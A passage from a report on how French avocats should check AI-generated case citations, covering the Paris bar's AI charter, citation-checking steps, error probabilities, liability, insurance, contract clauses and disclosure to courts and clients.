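A firm can also make such rules binding on its own avocats by contract. In July 2026 the Paris bar published a template for this, the *Charte relative à l’usage de l’Intelligence Artificielle à destination des membres avocats* (Barreau de Paris, 2026). The template does not bind the profession (Boero, 2026, *Les avocats ont désormais leur charte IA à Paris*), but once a firm adopts it, its avocats must sign it and take training before they get access to any AI tool. They must check AI content before sending it to a client, a court or an opponent, and using AI does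 not reduce their liability.

The firm reviews each approved tool at least once a year, and immediately if the supplier's owner, terms of use or hosting changes in a way that affects data protection. A new language model does not by itself trigger a review, although it could change how often the tool is wrong.

Professional secrecy limits which tools an avocat may use, and for what. According to the Collège de déontologie, an avocat may put an abstract legal question to any tool, but may send information that identifies the client or the case only to a closed system with a space reserved for the firm. The dismissed employee's avocat could therefore ask a general chatbot for case law on the damages cap, but could not paste in the draft submissions.

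### Checking one citation

Suppose an AI assistant tells the avocat that judges may exceed the cap, and cites the cour d'appel de Paris ruling of 16 March 2021 with a case number. The avocat has four questions to answer before using it.

1. **Does the judgment exist?** This ruling predates Judilibre's systematic coverage of civil appeals, so the avocat needs a commercial database or a copy from the court.
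2. **Do the date and number match?** The avocat compares the court, chamber, date and number with the judgment itself.
3. **Does the passage support the point?** The avocat reads the court's own reasons, as distinct from its account of the parties' arguments. In this case they do support it, because the Paris court awarded more than the cap.
4. **Has a higher court overturned it?** The avocat looks for later rulings in the same case and finds that the Cour de cassation quashed this one on 11 May 2022.

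The citation is real, accurate and on point, but it fails the last check, so an avocat who stopped after the third check would have filed it.

The supposed SOS Racisme ruling in the Bordeaux case failed at the first step. One reference in the Orléans filing, Conseil d'État, 30 December 2013, no. 367533, failed at the third step. The filing cited it on house arrest, but the tribunal found that it did not deal with the substance of that subject.

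Commentaries are a weak source for the second step. The CNB and Morgan Lewis give the same case number for the Périgueux judgment, but Fidal gives a different one. The two matching numbers do not settle which is correct, because one source may have copied from the other.

The CNB recommends comparing any AI summary of a judgment with the official text. A careful avocat would also search for important rulings that the tool left out, as the Conseil d'État expects of its judges.

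### Why a spot check is not enough

Checking only a few of the judgments cited in a filing saves time but can miss a false citation, even when errors are rare. Suppose a filing has 20 citations, each with an independent 2% chance of being false. The chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. The 2% is an assumption, since nobody seems to have published a rate for the French tools.

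If exactly one of 20 citations is false and the avocat checks five at random, the chance of finding it is 25%. Checking ten raises the chance to 50%. If instead each citation independently has a 2% chance of being false, and the five checked are all sound, the chance that at least one of the other 15 is false is still 1 − 0.98¹⁵, or about 26%.

Confirming only that all 20 judgments exist also leaves a large risk. If half of the false citations are to real judgments that do not support the point, each citation still has a 1% chance of being false, and the filing has about an 18% chance of containing at least one false citation. An avocat who reads every judgment and catches nine in ten false citations reduces the filing's risk to about 4%.

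In practice, errors probably cluster, because a tool that finds nothing on an unusual point may produce several bad citations for it. At the same average error rate, fewer filings would then contain errors, but those filings would contain more of them, so checking a sample of their citations would be more likely to catch one. An avocat short of time should start with the points on which the law looks surprisingly favourable.

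The easiest way to reduce the risk of a false citation is to cite fewer cases. With five citations instead of 20, the chance that at least one is false falls to about 10%, and checking them at six minutes each takes half an hour instead of two hours. French filings do not have to cite case law, so dropping the weaker references does the client little harm.

### Automatic citation checkers

Software can do part of this checking. In 2025 the Paris bar negotiated a reduced price for its members on Pappers Justice, a case-law database with an AI tool called PappersCheck. The bar says PappersCheck detects inconsistencies and errors in documents. Another module extracts the case law from a Word or PDF file. Charlotin's PelAIkan is a similar product. There seems to be no published test of how well either works on French filings.

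A simple checker extracts each reference, looks it up in a database and lists those with no match. This answers the first question above, and also the second if the software compares dates. A genuine tribunal administratif judgment from 2012 could trigger a false warning if the database does not include it, and an invented number that happens to belong to another case would pass if the software did not check the date.

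The fourth question requires a database that links each ruling to any later one in the same case. Only the third requires software that can interpret the ruling, and a language model used for this can misread it, as the first tool did.

A checker can still reduce the risk a good deal. Suppose it catches 84% of false citations, about the share of planted errors that GPT-5 found in American briefs, and wrongly flags 8% of sound ones. It would then give about two warnings on average for the filing with 20 citations, most of them false alarms. If it gave no warnings, the chance that the filing contained a false citation would fall from 33% to about 7%.

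The remaining 7% matters most if the avocat doesn't read the judgments because no warnings appeared. Professional secrecy also limits the use of outside checkers, since a draft usually identifies the client. The avocat can avoid this problem by sending only the list of references, but the checker then can't tell whether a judgment supports the argument.

### What an error can cost the avocat

The CNB warns that an avocat who uses unchecked AI content risks disciplinary proceedings as well as civil liability. Disciplinary sanctions range from a warning to disbarment. The disciplinary risk looks modest so far, because French courts' remarks on false citations had led to no professional consequences by March 2026.

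The Barreau de Paris makes its members responsible for ensuring that associates, trainees, staff and outside contractors follow the rules. A partner who signs an associate's draft is responsible for its citations, even without knowing that AI wrote it, as is an avocat who adopts a judgment that a client found with ChatGPT. Under their code, avocats who practise before the top courts may refuse to present an argument that a client has expressly requested, provided they tell the client. Refusing is the safe course if nobody can find the ruling on which the argument rests.

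To obtain damages from a lawyer, a client has to prove a fault, a loss and a causal link between them. An invented citation makes the fault easy to prove. The loss is harder to prove, since the client might have lost the case anyway.

French courts compensate a client for the chance lost through a lawyer's error. Suppose an employer offered a dismissed employee €11,000 to settle. Her avocat, relying on an invented ruling, told her that courts go above the legal cap on compensation for unfair dismissal, so she refused, and the tribunal awarded her €8,000. She is €3,000 worse off. If the court thinks there was an 80% chance that she would have accepted the offer with correct advice, it awards her 80% of that loss, or €2,400. Many such errors may never lead to a claim because the sum at stake can be smaller than the cost of suing.

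Avocats must carry professional liability insurance, which would normally pay the €2,400. The Barreau de Paris warns that an insurer could refuse the claim if it shows that the avocat did not check the information. It cites no policy or ruling for this, and the warning is probably too broad. Under the Insurance Code, insurers cover losses caused by the insured's own fault unless the policy has a clear and limited exclusion, but they never cover intentional fault. Forgetting to check a citation is ordinary carelessness, which liability insurance is meant to cover.

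An avocat's professional liability policy could exclude unchecked AI output. According to Chubb's guide for businesses, *Souscrire une assurance à l'ère de l'IA*, wrong advice from an AI model can still lead to a professional liability claim, and the insurer advises customers to check their policies for gaps and changed exclusions. In *Lawyers test case for professional liability AI risks* (Royle, 2026), a broker said American insurers had so far avoided sweeping AI exclusions so as not to damage relations with their clients. French insurers may behave differently. An avocat can read the policy to see whether it contains such an exclusion, and can keep a dated note of each check of AI output in case the insurer asks.

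The RIN lists the time spent and the research done among the factors that determine an avocat's fee. The CNB accepts that AI can lower fees because it saves time, or raise them because the tools cost money. It wants fees to stay fair, predictable and proportionate to the service. An avocat can easily justify billing two hours spent reading judgments. A client who is billed for ten hours of research and then learns that half the judgments do not exist has a strong case for asking the head of the bar to reduce the bill.

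### Clauses that shift the risk

The Barreau de Paris expects some avocats to be tempted to limit this liability in their fee agreements, but considers the legal validity of such clauses uncertain. The CNB says that telling a client about AI does not limit the avocat's liability. It cites a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union of 15 January 2015 (C-537/13), which it says held that a clause limiting a lawyer's liability towards a consumer was unfair.

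That citation fails the third question. The judgment exists, and its date and number are right, but the dispute was about a Lithuanian lawyer's fees, and the Court did not rule on a clause limiting liability. It held that EU law on unfair terms applies to lawyers' standard contracts with consumers. This makes a limiting clause risky, because a judge can examine it and refuse to apply it. By this report's definitions, the citation is unsupported. The guide that contains it urges avocats to check their own citations. Nothing suggests that AI produced the citation.

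Avocats have more freedom to negotiate their liability with business clients. But French law does not let anyone exclude liability for deliberate or gross fault, and a court might well treat fifteen unchecked references in one filing as gross fault.

The model clauses in circulation do not limit liability. The CNB's version informs the client that the avocat may use AI for research, document analysis and drafting, and remains responsible for all the work. Legaia's *Clause relative à l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle*, which the company's AI assistant drafted and an academic reviewed, also has the client promise not to put confidential information from the file into unsecured AI tools.

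Both clauses may increase the avocat's risk of liability. The avocat promises in the CNB's clause that analysis, reasoning and judgment remain exclusively human, and in Legaia's that the results are checked critically and systematically. An avocat who copies an unchecked AI paragraph therefore breaks a written promise as well as a professional duty, and the client will find the promise easier to invoke than the duty.

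Vendors leave the risk with the avocat, as in the GenIA-L contract. The Barreau de Paris advises members to read the sections of a vendor's terms on personal data, liability and users' rights first, and provides a 24-point checklist. Most points concern data and security. Only one, whether the tool suits French law, deals directly with the quality of the answers, and none covers error rates. The checklist does include guaranteed service levels, meaning availability, response times and penalties for missing them. A contract with these guarantees could make the vendor liable for downtime but not for an invented judgment.

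An avocat could try to recover the loss from the vendor. French law disregards a clause that deprives a contract's essential obligation of its substance, and an advertisement promising answers "sans hallucination" would help the avocat's claim. But one wrong citation hardly deprives a service of its substance when the contract describes that service as probabilistic, and the vendor would reply that the avocat had a duty to check.

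Self-represented litigants have no professional duty to check AI output and no insurance for errors. Consumer law protects them better than it protects lawyers against clauses that exclude liability, but they would first have to show that the chatbot's supplier owed them a correct answer, which is doubtful. For now they bear the consequences of an error themselves, including any fine.

### Disclosure and sanctions

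The CNB argues against telling the court that AI was used, because the avocat has necessarily checked, reread and corrected the AI's answers, so the filing is as good as one written without AI. No rule makes avocats reveal which staff, software or books they used. The CNB also fears that full transparency would limit their freedom to choose their methods.

This argument assumes that avocats "necessarily" check, but the guide itself quotes the Périgueux, Orléans and Bordeaux rulings, in which someone plainly had not. Disclosure is pointless when avocats do their duty, but judges are worried about the cases in which they don't.

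Disclosure would probably do little about the other cases, though. If most avocats use AI, most filings would carry the same sentence, and the judge would still have to look up the citations. Careless avocats are also the least likely to make the declaration, and some avocats may not know that a feature of their database uses generative AI. The magistrats' union suggested asking avocats which tool they had used. That would be more informative, but it would not show whether anyone had read the judgments.

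The case for telling clients about AI use is stronger. Most of them want to know, they pay for the work, and the information concerns their own file. The CNB quotes its former president Christiane Féral-Schuhl, who argued in October 2024 that avocats should not use AI without full transparency towards clients and colleagues. Others in the profession compare AI to a legal database, which avocats use without disclosing it. That comparison was better when databases only returned documents. The objection about independence is also weaker here, because an avocat who informs a client is not asking for permission.

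Existing duties cover false citations, so France hardly needs an AI-specific offence. Enforcement is weaker, because French judges have few ways to make the avocat pay for the time a false citation wastes. The Supreme Court of British Columbia used such a power in February 2024, when it ordered a lawyer to pay the other side's costs after she cited two invented cases.

The European Court of Human Rights likewise applied a general provision on representatives' conduct, rather than an AI rule, when it excluded the Romanian lawyer in November 2026. The chamber found that she had harmed the administration of justice. The Court had invited her local bar in Iași to comment, but the bar did not reply. This is weak evidence about other bars, but it is a reason not to rely on professional bodies alone.

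If French judges had a similar power over avocats, an avocat would be less willing to annoy a judge when defending a client requires it, because that judge could impose a penalty. A narrow rule would reduce this danger. For example, a judge could charge the avocat only for the costs of looking for judgments that do not exist, whatever tool or person produced the reference.

A duty to attach every judgment cited, or link to it on an official site, would be simpler still. It would cover human mistakes too, and judges would not have to guess who used AI. Avocats would object to the extra pages, but a link takes one line, and the judgments that are not online are the ones a court most needs to see.

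In slides dated 12 December 2025, six days before the Périgueux court issued its warning, the Conseil national des barreaux (2025) imagined a crisis in 2030 in which an AI tool invents case references, causes a serious fault in an avocat's advice and destroys public trust.

The bar before the top courts would be a good place to try a rule on attaching cited judgments, because it is small and deals mainly with the Conseil d'État and the Cour de cassation, whose rulings are nearly all online already. The Collège de déontologie notes only that no general duty to inform judges is currently envisaged, and it encourages its members to work out common guidelines with the two courts.
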